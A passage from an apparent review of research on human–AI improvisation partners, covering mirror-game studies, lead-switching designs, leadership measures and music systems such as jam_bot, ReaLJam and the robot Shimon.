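4. The program finds the closest match in a library of recorded clips and fades it in.

Music can't directly copy a dancer's movements, so the network has to learn which music suits which movement. It learned this from 18,000 short recordings of dance with music. The network also uses the previous music clip to give the music some continuity, so the same movement can lead to different clips depending on what was already playing. A dancer who moves very little may hear ambient music, while energetic break-dancing leads to rhythmic clips.

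Three people with different amounts of dance training improvised with the system for up to 30 minutes each. They reported that they alternated between taking ideas from the music and trying to change it, for example by moving energetically during a quiet passage. After a large change in their energy, the music took 5 to 10 seconds to adapt. Vechtomova and Bos chose this delay so that the music would stay coherent, but it means the system can follow a dancer's mood and is too slow to respond to individual movements.

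The recordings show a modest link between movement and sound. Measures of movement energy accounted for about 20% of the variation in a measure of overall tone colour, the sound feature they predicted best. That figure is probably somewhat inflated, because it is the highest among the 47 features Vechtomova and Bos examined. The correlation also can't show which partner influenced the other, because the dancers were listening to the music as they moved. When the dancers got tired and slowed down, the music became quieter. That may suit an exercise class, but a human musician might have tried to energise them instead.

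### Imitating and avoiding in a mirroring task

Few experiments have directly compared copying a partner with contrasting with them. *How Bodily Interaction Shapes Creativity* (Su and Ye, 2026) compared the two in two experiments at a middle school in Guangzhou, China, using versions of the mirror game. The experiments varied whether players imitated or did the opposite of each other (the direction of the interaction) and who had to respond to whom (its type).

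In the first experiment, 477 pupils each played with a virtual partner on a computer. Either the partner responded to the pupil, the pupil responded to the partner, or each responded to the other. Su and Ye measured creativity with a separate task, in which pupils thought of as many new uses as they could for chopsticks and keys. The table gives the average number of ideas for chopsticks.

| | Imitating | Avoiding |
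|---|---|---|
| Machine responds to pupil | 15.5 | 16.8 |
| Pupil responds to machine | 15.3 | 14.3 |
| Both respond | 12.2 | 17.2 |

When both players responded to each other, they came up with five more ideas for chopsticks after avoiding each other's movements than after imitating them. For keys, they came up with 14.8 ideas after avoiding and 11.0 after imitating. The ideas for chopsticks were also rated more original after mutual avoidance, but the difference in originality for keys was not statistically significant. Su and Ye conclude that joint improvisation had significant advantages, but joint improvisation with imitation produced the fewest ideas of any condition.

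The machine ran the same program in the "both respond" condition as when it alone responded, and only the instructions to the pupils differed. The gap between 15.5 and 12.2 ideas therefore can't come from the machine becoming more collaborative, and the design doesn't support the conclusion that an AI partner should contrast more than it copies. Two players who each try to follow the other may find the game harder, like the two musicians who both overcorrect. The pupils' positions did differ more from the machine's when both imitated each other than when only one did.

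Su and Ye also assigned whole classes to conditions, two classes to each, and their analysis did not account for differences between classes. A condition could therefore look better just because one of its classes had more talkative or inventive pupils. Su and Ye ran many statistical tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and the combination of direction and type explained only about 3% of the variation in ideas for chopsticks.

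In the second experiment, 106 pairs of pupils played the game with each other instead of a machine, then suggested solutions to an everyday school problem. This time mutual avoidance had no advantage. Among pairs who were avoiding each other, those with a leader and a follower produced 18.0 ideas on average, compared with 14.2 for those without assigned roles. Leader–follower pairs also came up with more kinds of idea when the follower imitated (8.7) than when the follower avoided (6.7). The partners and the creativity task both differed from the first experiment, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they give a designer no general reason to prefer contrast. Both experiments measured ideas about objects or school life and neither rated the quality of the movement, so a pair could score well even if their movement was dull.

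## Deciding who leads and when the lead changes

Most useful AI dance partners would lead at some times and follow at others, rather than only copying the dancer or ignoring them. A designer therefore has to decide how the lead passes between human and AI.

| Arrangement | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI always follows | The human stays in control, and a bad idea from the AI can't derail them | The human has to supply every new idea |
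| The AI always leads | The pair can move fast, and a hesitant human has something to respond to | The human may stop feeling that the result is theirs |
| They take scheduled turns | Both know whose turn it is, as when jazz soloists trade four bars each | A turn may end in the middle of an idea |
| They switch on a cue | The lead changes when one of them has a reason to change it | The other may miss the cue, or see one where there was none |
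| Nobody leads | Either can start something at any moment | Both may wait, or pull in different directions |

A research project described on CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research it funds, found in controlled experiments that leading strengthens people's sense of agency and following weakens it. This is a reason to have the AI follow. But some of the most closely coordinated movement researchers have recorded came from pairs of people with no leader.

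### Two handles and no leader

According to Noy, in *The Mirror Game*, he and Uri Alon, scientists who also performed improvised theatre, chose the mirror game because they wanted an exercise that was simple enough to measure but could still produce the feeling of moving as one. In *The mirror game as a paradigm for studying the dynamics*, Noy, Dekel and Alon (2011) recorded expert actors and musicians playing it. Players moved handles along half-metre tracks. Each game had nine one-minute rounds, alternating between rounds with a named leader and rounds without one. The players did not talk, and the experimenter left the room.

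When one player led, the follower's small corrections made the follower's hand waver two or three times a second. Noy compares the follower to a dog that overshoots whenever the rabbit it is chasing turns. Without a leader, the experts reached a wider range of speeds and stayed within 40 ms of each other. People need about 100 ms to react, so the players must have been predicting each other's movements.

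For about 15% of the leaderless time, both hands moved smoothly together without this wavering, in what Noy calls co-confident motion. It usually lasted 5 to 20 seconds, and the movement often sped up until it broke down. During the rest of the leaderless time, these expert players repeatedly swapped the lead without any signal.

Noy and colleagues explain those spells with a model in which each player's movement is the sum of two parts. One part reacts to the gap between the hands by closing it. The other learns the partner's movement and predicts how it will continue. When both players predict the same movement, they have no gap left to correct and the wavering stops.

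Beginners, by contrast, were less synchronised without a leader than with one, used a smaller range of movements, and almost never reached co-confident motion. *Patterns of Joint Improvisation in Adults with Autism Spectrum Disorder* cites earlier work in which beginners did reach it when paired with an expert. It found that 34 adults with autism could too, although their smooth spells were rarer and shorter than those of 35 other adults. Perhaps only one partner needs the skill. If so, an AI that had it could improvise without a leader even with people who have never improvised before.

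### What players feel

*Being in the zone* complicates the comparison between led and leaderless play. Nine pairs of experts played two-minute rounds while wearing heart monitors. Co-confident motion filled only 7% of the time on average, ranging from 1% to 26% between pairs. It was no more common without a leader than with one, and the speed of movement did not differ either. The earlier finding that naming a leader makes the movement worse may therefore depend on the players, or on how researchers detect smooth motion, since the method changed between the studies. A named follower who gets to know the leader's habits may also start predicting the leader's movements instead of reacting to them, so the assigned role may not describe how that player actually moves.

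Afterwards the players watched videos of their leaderless rounds and turned a dial to show how together they had felt. Their hearts beat faster in moments that both rated highly, even compared with other moments when they moved just as fast. Those moments overlapped only weakly with smooth, synchronized ("co-confident") motion, perhaps because players sometimes felt close while barely moving. Designing a virtual player only for smooth synchrony would not encourage it to stay still with its partner.

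### Four players, and pairs who talk

In *Coordinated Interpersonal Behaviour in Collective Dance Improvisation*, Himberg, Laroche and colleagues (2018) had four people stand in a circle, each with an arm stretched toward the middle, and mirror one another without assigned roles. Nobody can mirror three people at once, so, unlike in a pair, each player has to decide whom to move with.

Four experienced dancers played a movement game before and after an exercise in which they held a sheet of paper between them, dropped it, and kept moving as if it were still there. In the first game, their movements matched poorly and large gestures spread slowly. In the second, all four moved closely together, with the smallest delays between neighbours. Sixteen other people, half with no background in music or dance, mostly took short turns at leading instead. Several insisted that there could be no movement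 without a leader.

The contrast between the groups suggests that leaderless play takes experience, but there was only one group of experts, and the groups also prepared differently. The less experienced groups had spent the time between their games taking turns to move objects on the floor, which may have taught them to take turns in the mirror game. Still, an AI partner for beginners may do better to take the lead and give it up openly than to wait for leaderless movement to emerge. It should also allow time for a response, since people took up to several seconds to adopt a new gesture and ignored some gestures altogether.

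The lead often changes in conversation, too. *A Dialogue Game for Eliciting Balanced Collaboration* (2024) describes 73 games in which pairs of people recruited online had to agree on where to place things. One player dominated throughout in 32.9% of the games. In 11.0%, the pair began with an even exchange and one player later took the lead. In 19.2%, one player led at first and the exchange later became balanced, typically because the other player had not fully understood the task or was reluctant to talk in the first round. This gives designers a reason to let an AI lead at the start and step back as the human gains confidence, which none of the fixed arrangements allows.

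### Telling who leads from the movement

To find the leader in a recording, researchers slide one player's movement along the other's in time until the two match best. For movements $x(t)$ and $y(t)$, they calculate the correlation

$$r(\tau) = \mathrm{corr}\big(x(t),\, y(t+\tau)\big)$$

for a range of time shifts $\tau$. The shift with the highest correlation is the lag. Himberg and colleagues did this for the fingertips of every pair in the circle.

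Suppose Ana and Ben each sweep a hand back and forth once every two seconds, and Ben makes every movement 150 ms after Ana. The correlations are as follows.

| How much earlier Ben's movement is shifted | Correlation with Ana's |
|---|---|
| −150 ms (shifted later) | 0.59 |
| 0 ms | 0.89 |
| 150 ms | 1.00 |
| 300 ms | 0.89 |

The match is perfect at 150 ms, so Ana appears to lead by that much. Shifting Ben's movement 1,850 ms later would also produce a perfect match, because the sweep repeats every two seconds. Researchers have to assume the shorter lag is correct.

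Now suppose that "Ben" is a recording, and that Ana has watched it often enough to know what comes next. She reaches every turn 150 ms before the recording does. The correlations are exactly those in the table, but Ana can't be leading, because nothing she does changes the recording. Two real people moving to a drumbeat could also produce the table if Ben reacted to the beat more slowly than Ana. Lag shows who moves earlier, and that person is often, but not always, the one being followed.

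A lag of zero is just as ambiguous. If Ana leads by 150 ms for half a minute and Ben then leads by the same amount for another half minute, the correlation over the whole minute is highest at a shift of zero, where it is 0.89. The pair looks leaderless, although one of them was always leading. Calculating the lag over shorter stretches would reveal the swap, but short stretches contain less movement and give less reliable lags.

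Information measures compare two predictions instead. One uses only Ben's past movement to predict his next movement, while the other also uses Ana's past. In the simplest version, called Granger causality after the economist Clive Granger, Ana's influence on Ben is

$$F_{\text{Ana}\to\text{Ben}} = \ln\frac{\text{error variance using Ben's past}}{\text{error variance using both pasts}}.$$

If Ana's past reduces the error variance in predicting Ben from 4 to 3 square millimetres, her influence on him is 0.29. If Ben's past reduces the error variance in predicting Ana only from 4 to 3.9, his influence on her is 0.03. Transfer entropy measures the same kind of improvement in bits and also detects nonlinear relationships. Both methods can measure influence in both directions at once, which a single lag can't.

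These calculations still fail with the recording. Ana turns before it does, so her movements help to predict it, and the calculations wrongly show her influencing it. The drumbeat can also cause errors.

Researchers can test whether one player influences the other by perturbing the first player's movement. For example, they can delay an avatar's turn by 200 ms and check whether the partner's next turn comes later than it otherwise would. If the partner is a recording, delaying the player's hand would leave it unchanged, which shows that the player isn't leading it. However, perturbations interrupt the improvisation under study. With a programmed partner, researchers can also cut the connection between the players altogether.

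### Virtual players for the mirror game

Zhai and colleagues based their virtual player on eight pairs of people, each of which improvised together three times. To check for a leader, they measured relative phase, which expresses the lag between players as a fraction of the movement's cycle. In seven pairs it varied widely around zero. In the eighth, the same player ended up ahead every time, even though nobody had assigned a leader. Zhai and colleagues take the wide spread as a sign that neither player clearly led, but a pair that kept swapping the lead could also produce that spread.

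Recordings of people playing alone show that each person has a characteristic way of moving, which can be seen in how much time they spend at each speed. When two people improvise together, both depart from their own pattern and move more alike. A good virtual player should therefore have its own way of moving and partly adapt it to its partner's.

The virtual player plans its movement afresh every 40 ms by making the following cost as small as it can:

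$$J = \frac{\theta_p}{2}(x-r)^2 + \frac{\theta_\sigma}{2}\int(\dot x-\sigma)^2dt + \frac{\theta_v}{2}\int(\dot x-\dot r)^2dt + \frac{\eta}{2}\int u^2dt.$$

Here $x$ is the virtual player's position and $r$ the human's, both at the end of the 40 ms, and the dots mark their velocities. $\sigma$ is the velocity in a recording of a different person playing alone, and $u$ is the effort the movement takes. The weights $\theta_p$, $\theta_\sigma$ and $\theta_v$ add up to 1 and determine who leads.

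| $\theta_p$ (stay close) | $\theta_\sigma$ (own style) | $\theta_v$ (match velocity) | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Follows the human perfectly |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Leads blindly by replaying the recording |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Copies the human's velocity, possibly from a distance |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | The setting used with a person |

In the last row, style and velocity matching have equal weight. If the recorded speed is 10 cm per second and the human is moving at 30, those two terms alone would produce a speed of 20. The weights therefore set how much each partner leads, and a designer could shift the lead during a game by changing them. Zhai and colleagues kept the weights fixed and left changing them during play to future work.

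When two virtual players played each other in simulation, their synchrony and relative phase were close to those of the human pairs they represented. But Zhai and colleagues had chosen the weights by trial and error to match those pairs, so the result shows only that the model can describe the pairs, not that it can predict their behavior. In the session they present between a virtual player and a real person, the average gap between the players was 16% of the range of movement. The gap stayed below 14% in all the human pairs, though Zhai and colleagues call the results comparable. The equipment differed, so the comparison isn't exact.

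The virtual player is also a weaker predictor than the players in Noy's model. It assumes the human will keep moving at their latest velocity for the next 40 ms, so it registers every change of direction late. The three measures that Zhai and colleagues used (the gap, the pattern of speeds and relative phase) don't directly detect the follower's wavering. Their results therefore show a fairly close, balanced exchange, but not that a human and a machine reached co-confident motion.

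Llobera, Jacquat and colleagues (2022), in *Playing the mirror game in virtual reality with an autonomous character*, moved the game to whole virtual bodies. Participants made circles with their hands for a minute at a time, facing a character that did the same. Another person controlled it in one round, and a program in two others. The program adjusted the speed of each hand according to

$$\dot\omega = K\sin(\theta_H-\theta_V),$$

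plus a term that kept the character's two hands together. $\omega$ is the speed at which the character's hand circles, and $\theta_H$ and $\theta_V$ are the positions of the human's and the character's hands around their circles. When the human is slightly ahead, the character speeds up, and when the human is slightly behind, it slows down. $K$ sets how strongly it responds. Llobera and colleagues chose a small value by hand, so that people could feel their influence without seeing a mirror image, and the character kept moving even if they stopped. In the other programmed round they set $K$ to zero, which cut the connection.

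After each round, 34 people rated ten statements from −3 to +3.

| Statement | Not connected | Connected |
|---|---|---|
| I did the task fluidly and smoothly | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| My movements influenced the character | −0.1 | 1.3 |
| The character influenced my movements | 1.8 | 0.9 |

All three differences were statistically significant. No rating differed significantly between the connected program and the human partner, but with so few participants, this doesn't prove that the two felt the same to them. Circling the hands also leaves much less to invent than the original game does.

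If people had recognised that the unconnected character could not respond at all, they would have chosen −3. The typical rating was instead −0.1, close to neutral, so a person's impression of leading is poor evidence that they are leading.

### Who should lead in a game

In *When Should I Lead or Follow*, Lobo, Koch and colleagues (2024) compared three of the arrangements. They built AI partners for *Geometry Friends*, a puzzle game in which a circle and a rectangle work together to collect diamonds. One partner led, another followed the human's initiative, and the third shifted between the two. Sixty people played with all three and rated them, so the comparison doesn't depend on who got which partner.

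People found partners warmer and more collaborative when the partners followed their initiative. Some still preferred the AI leader because it was independent and fast, even though it seemed less friendly. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) lists warmth and competence among the traits that earlier research links to successful teamwork with AI. In *Geometry Friends*, however, a player might have to accept less of one to get more of the other.

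Lobo and colleagues suggest that an AI leader may suit tasks where time is short. This is plausible, but people can like a fast partner in a puzzle game without performing well under its direction. An AI can also be fast because it does most of the work alone and barely leads its partner.

Since players disagree about what they want, a designer could let them decide. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), people could work with a partner whose behaviour they set themselves, one with fixed settings, or one whose settings they couldn't see. They mostly chose the partner they could adjust and judged it more predictable and effective. Having control may reassure people whichever settings they choose. But players who choose settings before the game can't anticipate when they will run out of ideas.

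A cue during play can change who leads, provided the right partner gives it. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) compared an assistant that helped when the user pressed a button with one that helped on a timer. Neither group knew the other version existed, but some people with the button wished the AI would notice when they were struggling and step in, and one person with the timer wanted a button. Both wishes make sense, because pressing a button takes attention when the user has least to spare, while a timer triggers help whether or not it is welcome.

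People change roles often when it is easy to do so. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) used a form of team chess in which one partner, the "brain", names the type of piece to move and the other, the "hand", chooses the move. The human could pick either role before each move. In 21 games, people switched on 405 of 1,167 moves, about 35%, and spent nearly equal time in both roles. They won 13 of the games, but their trust in the AI and satisfaction with it were low. Freedom to change roles evidently didn't make up for other faults in the partner. This freedom also requires time to choose, which a pianist in the middle of a phrase doesn't have.

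An AI that decides for itself whether to lead needs a reason to do so, and *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) proposes a way to measure whether it has one. A human and an AI each control a figure in a small maze, and they must reach a shared target in as few turns as possible. The AI's figure starts two moves closer to the target than the human's, two moves farther away, or at the same distance. On its first turn, the AI can move its own figure, guide the human, or defer.

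Suppose a model moves its own figure 90% of the time when its route is shorter, 70% when the routes are equal and 20% when the human's is shorter. The first two figures average 80%, and subtracting the third gives a selectivity of 60 percentage points. A model that always moves or always defers scores zero, so selectivity distinguishes a model that leads when it has an advantage from one that moves regardless of route length. Four of the paper's authors played all 480 episodes, which is enough to study the models' opening choices but not to learn how ordinary players respond to them. Improvisers also have no route lengths to compare, so an AI would first need some other sign of whose idea is more promising.

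Biswas and colleagues distinguished leading from going first in their cooking game. Their final agent committed to a dish first in 79.6% of 545 simulated games with new partners and in 88.1% of 452 games in a second, mixed setting. Because committing first shows only who was quicker, they also checked the partner's first choice of ingredient in the games where the agent had gone first. In the first setting, that ingredient belonged to the agent's dish 84% of the time. The agent therefore usually went first and was followed by its partner, although nobody had programmed it to lead.

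### Learning which part to take

A slower task gives an AI time to learn what its partner prefers. Lin, Ehsan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Following*, had 39 people write short stories with a language model. On each of its turns, the AI could rewrite the first half of the story, rewrite the second half, or write a review. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the beginning and leave the rest to the AI as far as possible. They did not tell the AI about this division of labour, so it had to discover it.

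It treated the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which an agent has to find the best of several options by trying them. After each turn, the writer rated both the AI's way of working and its text as good or bad. The way of working counted for 80% of the reward and the text for 20%, so a turn with a good way of working but bad text still earned 0.8. The agent then chose its next action by Thompson sampling. For each option, it drew a random estimate of the option's value from the range that was plausible given the ratings so far, then took the option with the highest estimate. This method usually picks an option with several good ratings, but occasionally picks one that the agent has hardly tried.

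The AI learned what to do on its turn, but a fixed rule decided when that turn came. Each new character the writer typed added 5 points, and each move to another part of the story added 100. Once the writer left a part with at least 200 points, the AI locked the text and took over, so typing 20 characters and moving on was enough. A progress bar showed the points building up, and the writer could also call the AI in early.

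Each person also worked with a version that chose among the three actions at random. People recognised that the learning version was learning and were significantly more satisfied with it. Some of the difference may come from the learning version asking for ratings, which can make a partner seem attentive, while the random version only offered to undo its changes. The writers' preferred division also stayed the same for all ten turns, but improvisers' preferences change as they play.

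Live music would need a different source of feedback, because a pianist can't rate each phrase as good or bad while playing the next one. The agent would have to infer approval from whether the pianist takes up its idea, and a response can take several seconds, as it did in the circle of dancers.

More initiative from the AI doesn't always improve the result. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) compared human-led and model-led idea generation and found that a reflective, human-led mode improved the ideas' quality while preserving their diversity and people's sense of ownership. But someone generating ideas can stop and reflect, and may need less prompting than a performer who has to keep going.

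### Changing roles on stage

A performing musician can settle some of these questions in rehearsal. Since 2023, the MIT Media Lab has worked with the keyboardist Jordan Rudess on jam_bot, a system that improvises with him in concert. Its models learned first from a general collection of music transcriptions, then from performances Rudess recorded for the project. According to MIT's *A model of virtuosity*, these recordings included bass lines, chords and melodies, so the models had examples of several parts a partner might play.

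*The jam_bot, a Real-Time System for Collaborative Free Improvisation* (Blanchard, Naseck and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can lead, accompany, or play call and response. The researchers produce these roles by changing the context the model receives and the other signals that guide it. A music language model continues whatever sequence it receives, so changing the sequence can change its role. It accompanies when it has to add chords to a melody still in progress, and answers when it receives a finished phrase and has to continue alone.

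Rudess also structured his improvised recordings to suit the role and style that each piece needed. He therefore made much of the decision about who would lead before the concert, when he chose what the model would learn from. This avoids the hardest problem in the mirror game, which is noticing a change of lead as it happens. It also means that the model can lead only within limits that Rudess helped to set.

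The system debuted at a sold-out concert, which Blanchard and colleagues report was a critical success. Rudess is one of the paper's authors, and a good reception doesn't show how much he and the model influenced each other. One test would be for Rudess to change key without warning in a passage where jam_bot was leading. The model's next phrase would show whether it was still responding to his playing.

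Blanchard, Naseck and colleagues (2026) write in *Enhancing Expressive Musical Conversation in the jam_bot* that their earlier strategies restricted tempo, form or musical roles, and they extend the system to allow a freer exchange. Agreed roles had made the first concerts manageable, since a performer who knows that the AI will accompany can concentrate on the melody. With fewer agreements in advance, the performer and the AI have to work out as they play whether a new phrase is an offer to lead or only an answer.

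## Showing the partner what comes next

A pianist who is about to slow down often signals this by breathing in, lifting a hand or looking up. An AI that plays through a loudspeaker does none of this, so its partner has to infer its plans from the notes it has already played. The two need to predict each other equally, because nobody can prepare for a chord change they don't expect. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work showing that AI music systems tend to lack interaction components, even though musicians want control and a way to tell what the system is doing.

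### How people make their actions easy to read

*Setup and Evaluation of a Robotic Lamp Mediating Musical Co-Creation* (Pollert, 2026) reviews research on how musicians signal to one another. Clarinet duos sway, bob and nod to show the pulse. They develop a shared vocabulary of movements for timing and expression, and rely less on facial expressions. Ensemble players use gaze to keep time together, and conductors look at a player to bring them in. The player can notice this look from the corner of an eye, without looking back.

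*Music, body, and machine* (Gao et al., 2024) cites evidence that head movements help musicians start a piece together and coordinate tempo changes. In difficult passages, performers may pause, look at each other and make larger preparatory movements than usual. Humans give some of these signals without extra effort, since a pianist has to lift a hand before bringing it down, but a machine's designer has to add them on purpose.

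People also exaggerate movements to help a partner. In 2014, Cordula Vesper and Michael Richardson studied pairs who had to reach targets in time with each other, although only one partner knew which target came next. That partner exaggerated the movement so that its goal was clear earlier.

Roboticists have made this idea precise. In 2013, Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguished predictable motion, which is what an observer expects once they know the goal, from legible motion, which lets an observer work out the goal early. Their observer assumes that the robot moves efficiently. After seeing it follow a partial path $\xi$ from its start $s$ to a point $q$, and with no prior reason to favour any goal, the observer judges each possible goal $G$ by

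$$P(G \mid \xi) \propto \exp\big(-[\,C(\xi) + V_G(q) - V_G(s)\,]\big).$$

$C(\xi)$ is the cost of the movement so far, and $V_G$ is the lowest possible cost of reaching $G$ from a given point. The bracket therefore measures how much of a detour the robot has made if $G$ is its goal.

Suppose a robot's hand is 40 cm from two drums that are 10 cm apart, and each centimetre of travel counts as one unit of effort. The robot intends to hit the drum on the right. If it heads straight there, an observer is only 60% sure of the target after the first 10 cm. If it swings out to the right first, the observer is 86% sure after the same distance. The detour adds less than 2 cm to the whole movement. Someone who already knew the target would find the curved path odd, so a designer has to know whether the robot's observer will already know the target.

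### ReaLJam's falling chords

*ReaLJam* shows its chords on a screen before they sound, since a loudspeaker can't signal the next chord by exaggerating a movement. The display resembles the game *Guitar Hero*, with upcoming chords falling toward a piano keyboard at the bottom of the screen. When a chord reaches the keyboard, it plays and its keys light up in blue. The human's notes light up in orange.

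The pianist's first note starts a listening period, normally eight beats, in which the AI plays nothing and collects the melody in sixteenth-note steps. Four steps before the period ends, a second model that can use the whole melody so far writes chords to go with it. The AI doesn't play these chords aloud, but it adds them to the history as if it had, which gives the main model, ReaLchords, a sensible accompaniment to continue.

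From then on, the AI keeps a planning window of upcoming chords it has already drafted. In the study below, the window was four beats long. Chords in the near part of the window, called the commit time, are final. The AI may still change later chords, which look semi-transparent. The pianist can set the length of the listening period, the planning window and the commit time, and can hide the chords.

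The client, a program in the pianist's browser, plays the chords, and a server runs the model. The client plays from its stored plan while the server works on a new one. If it had to wait for the server before each chord, any delay would leave a gap in the music. Suppose the planning window is four beats, the commit time is two, and a reply takes two beats to arrive.

1. At the start of beat 9, the client sends everything played through beat 8, along with the chords it has scheduled for beats 9 to 12.
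2. The chords for beats 9 and 10 are committed, so the client plays them while it waits.
3. The server guesses what the pianist will play in beats 9 and 10, keeps the committed chords under that guess, and writes new chords for beats 11 and 12.
4. The reply arrives at the start of beat 11. The client replaces its old chords for beats 11 and 12 with the new ones and sends its next request.

The pianist hears no gap, but the chords are based on old information. If the pianist moves up a semitone at the start of beat 9, just after a request is sent, the change doesn't reach the server until the next request at beat 11. That request can change only beats 13 and 14, so the accompaniment stays in the old key for at least four beats. If the key change comes late in beat 10, just before the request at beat 11, the wait is a little over two beats.

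The music continues without a gap as long as the planning window is longer than the wait for a reply. The commit time should also be at least as long as the wait. With a commit time of one beat, the server in this example would revise the chord for beat 10 after the client had already played it.

The real system responds in far less than two beats. Most replies arrive within 100 milliseconds, which, according to the paper, is fast enough to make a new plan at every step at 150 beats per minute. That is correct but leaves no margin, because a beat lasts 400 ms at that tempo and a sixteenth-note step lasts exactly 100 ms. At 180 beats per minute, a step lasts 83 ms, so a 100 ms reply arrives too late and the system relies on its stored chords. With a server this fast, the commit time matters more than the network. A four-beat commit time at 120 beats per minute gives a future visibility of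 about −2 seconds.

### A firm plan or a fresh one

Six musicians tested *ReaLJam* in one-hour video calls. After practising, each played a 45-second baseline with the chords visible, the metronome on, a four-beat commit time and eight beats of listening. Each then played eight more 45-second performances, each with one setting changed, in random order with a few constraints. After each of these, the musician compared it with the baseline and said which was more interesting, which adapted better to the melody, which gave more control and which was more enjoyable. In the table, a preference for the named setting counts as 1, a preference for the alternative as −1, and "no difference" as 0.

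| Setting | Interest | Adaptation | Control | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chords shown instead of hidden | −0.67 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two-beat commit time instead of four | 0.17 | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.00 |
| No commit time instead of four beats | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Five of the six musicians found the session more interesting when they could not see the upcoming chords. Yet five of the six chose to show the chords in a final performance where they picked the settings themselves. On enjoyment, the musicians split three against three in all three comparisons and nobody was indifferent, so the zeros reflect strong disagreement. With so few people, even a five-to-one majority could easily be chance.

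The musicians' comments explain some of the split. One had trouble fitting a melody to chords that weren't on the screen, while another hardly looked at the screen. One liked having no commit time because the chords came "just in time", but another felt the AI would "step on your toes" by changing them unpredictably.

Both reactions follow from the design. In the baseline, the commit time was as long as the planning window, so the musicians could rely on every chord they saw, but each chord was based on a melody four beats old. With no commit time, each chord could use the latest melody, but the display showed only provisional chords. Suppose each new plan has a 5% chance of changing any provisional chord, and the client gets a new plan every sixteenth note. A chord that appears four beats ahead then has a 44% chance of staying the same until it plays. With a two-beat commit time, the chance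 rises to 66%, and the pianist can rely on the chord for the last two beats.

The commit time also changed the sound. On *ReaLJam*'s demonstration page, performances without a commit time have more bursts of rapid chord changes, probably because the AI kept switching plans. The musician who hardly looked at the screen preferred the four-beat commit time on all four questions, so that preference must come from steadier chords rather than a more readable display. Changing the commit time with the display hidden would separate the two effects.

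The listening period had a clearer benefit. Without it, the AI's first chord clashed with the melody in all six recordings, and the AI usually took another chord or two to recover. The musicians rated their enjoyment at 4.3 out of 5 but their control and the AI's adaptation at only 2.7. Those ratings are for the system at its best. Seeing the AI's plan helped the musicians prepare for its chords but didn't give them much power to change what it played.

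### A robot that nods

A robot's movements can show a pianist what it plans to play, so the pianist doesn't have to read a screen. Shimon, the marimba-playing robot at Georgia Tech, has four arms that slide along a rail above the instrument. *Interactive improvisation with a robotic marimba player* (Hoffman and Weinberg, 2011) divides each of its gestures into a slow preparation and a fast strike. An arm may take more than a second to slide into place, but the mallet then falls in under 90 ms. Having the arm ready lets Shimon strike on time and lets a pianist see which notes are coming, though not exactly when.

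Shimon's head was designed purely for signalling. *The Creation of a Multi-Human, Multi-Robot Interactive Jam Session* (Weinberg, Blosser and colleagues, 2009) describes a version that was still an animation, which nods to the beat and turns toward the player with the highest "interest" score. The score depends on loudness, how many notes the player plays and other factors that the user can weight. When Shimon's own score is highest, it looks down at its arms. Its gaze therefore suggests whether it is listening to a human lead or taking the lead itself, though Weinberg and colleagues did not test whether musicians understood it that way.

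Before Shimon had a head, Hoffman and Weinberg tested whether seeing the robot helped pianists play in time with it. Six pianists each played a short jazz phrase 90 times. Each time, Shimon answered with three chords, and the pianist tried to play a bass note with each chord. The pianists could see Shimon in a third of the trials. In another third, a screen hid the robot but they could still hear it. In the rest, they heard a synthesised marimba through headphones.

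When Shimon kept exactly to the pianist's tempo, seeing it gave no advantage over the headphones. In other trials, Shimon sometimes answered slightly too fast or too slow. The first chord still came on the beat, and pianists could predict the third from the timing of the first two, so only the second was hard to predict. The pianists missed it by 129 ms on average when they could see the robot and by 163 ms when they could not, a difference that was not statistically significant ($p = 0.09$). A measure that distinguished early notes from late ones did show a significant difference. Pianists who could not see Shimon came in 75 ms early on average, while those who could came in 17 ms late, apparently because they waited for the arm to move.

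The 17 ms is an average in which early and late notes cancel, so individual notes may have been further off. The tests also treated every chord as independent evidence, although all the chords came from the same six people.

Gao and colleagues later tested the finished head. Thirteen pianists learned the melody of a written piece and played it while Shimon accompanied them at about 110 beats per minute. In some performances, Shimon sped up or slowed down by 20 beats per minute, gradually or suddenly, at moments the pianists didn't know in advance. When the head was in use, it nodded to the beat and turned toward the pianist one bar before a tempo change. The table gives the average gap between the pianist's notes and their correct times.

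| | Steady tempo | Changing tempo |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only, from speakers | 33 ms | 58 ms |
| Shimon's arms moving | 35 ms | 56 ms |
| Arms and head moving | 35 ms | 45 ms |

Both experiments suggest that a visual signal helps only when the sound leaves something uncertain. At a steady tempo, a nod gave the pianists no information they couldn't already get from the sound. When the tempo changed, the head reduced the error by 11 ms compared with the arms alone. That difference was only just significant ($p = 0.047$), and the analysis again treated repeated performances by one pianist as independent. The pianists reported a larger benefit than the recordings show, rating their own synchrony at 5.9 out of 7 with the head and 4.4 without it.

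Shimon's head signalled changes that the pianists could not otherwise foresee. A light flashing one bar before each change might have helped as much, but Gao and colleagues did not test this. Shimon followed a fixed programme and never adjusted to the pianist, so the results show how well people follow a robot that signals, but not how well the two adapt to each other.

Some pianists said the head distracted them too much from the music. Five of the thirteen concentrated mainly on the sound, the score or the keyboard, so they could easily miss a turn of the head. Motor noise also distracted pianists in Hoffman and Weinberg's experiment. When Shimon, hidden from view, followed their tempo exactly, those who could hear it moving kept time less well than those wearing headphones, perhaps because they tried to use the noise as a cue.

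Whether the pianist could see the robot also affected how audiences rated the performance. Hoffman and Weinberg filmed two pianists improvising with Shimon and asked people online to rate the clips. The 21 who gave usable answers rated the duo about one point better coordinated on a seven-point scale when the pianist could see the robot. They also thought Shimon played better, although it used the same program throughout. The ratings may have been higher because the pianist played differently or simply looked more engaged.

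A robot can also signal its intentions through the music itself. *Humanoid Musical Robots as Experimental Interfaces for Music-Evoked Emotion* (2026) describes WAS-5, which either follows a person's tapping or changes its own tempo to draw the tapping toward 60 or 120 beats per minute. The person doesn't have to look up, but learns of a tempo change only once it has begun.

### Showing confidence

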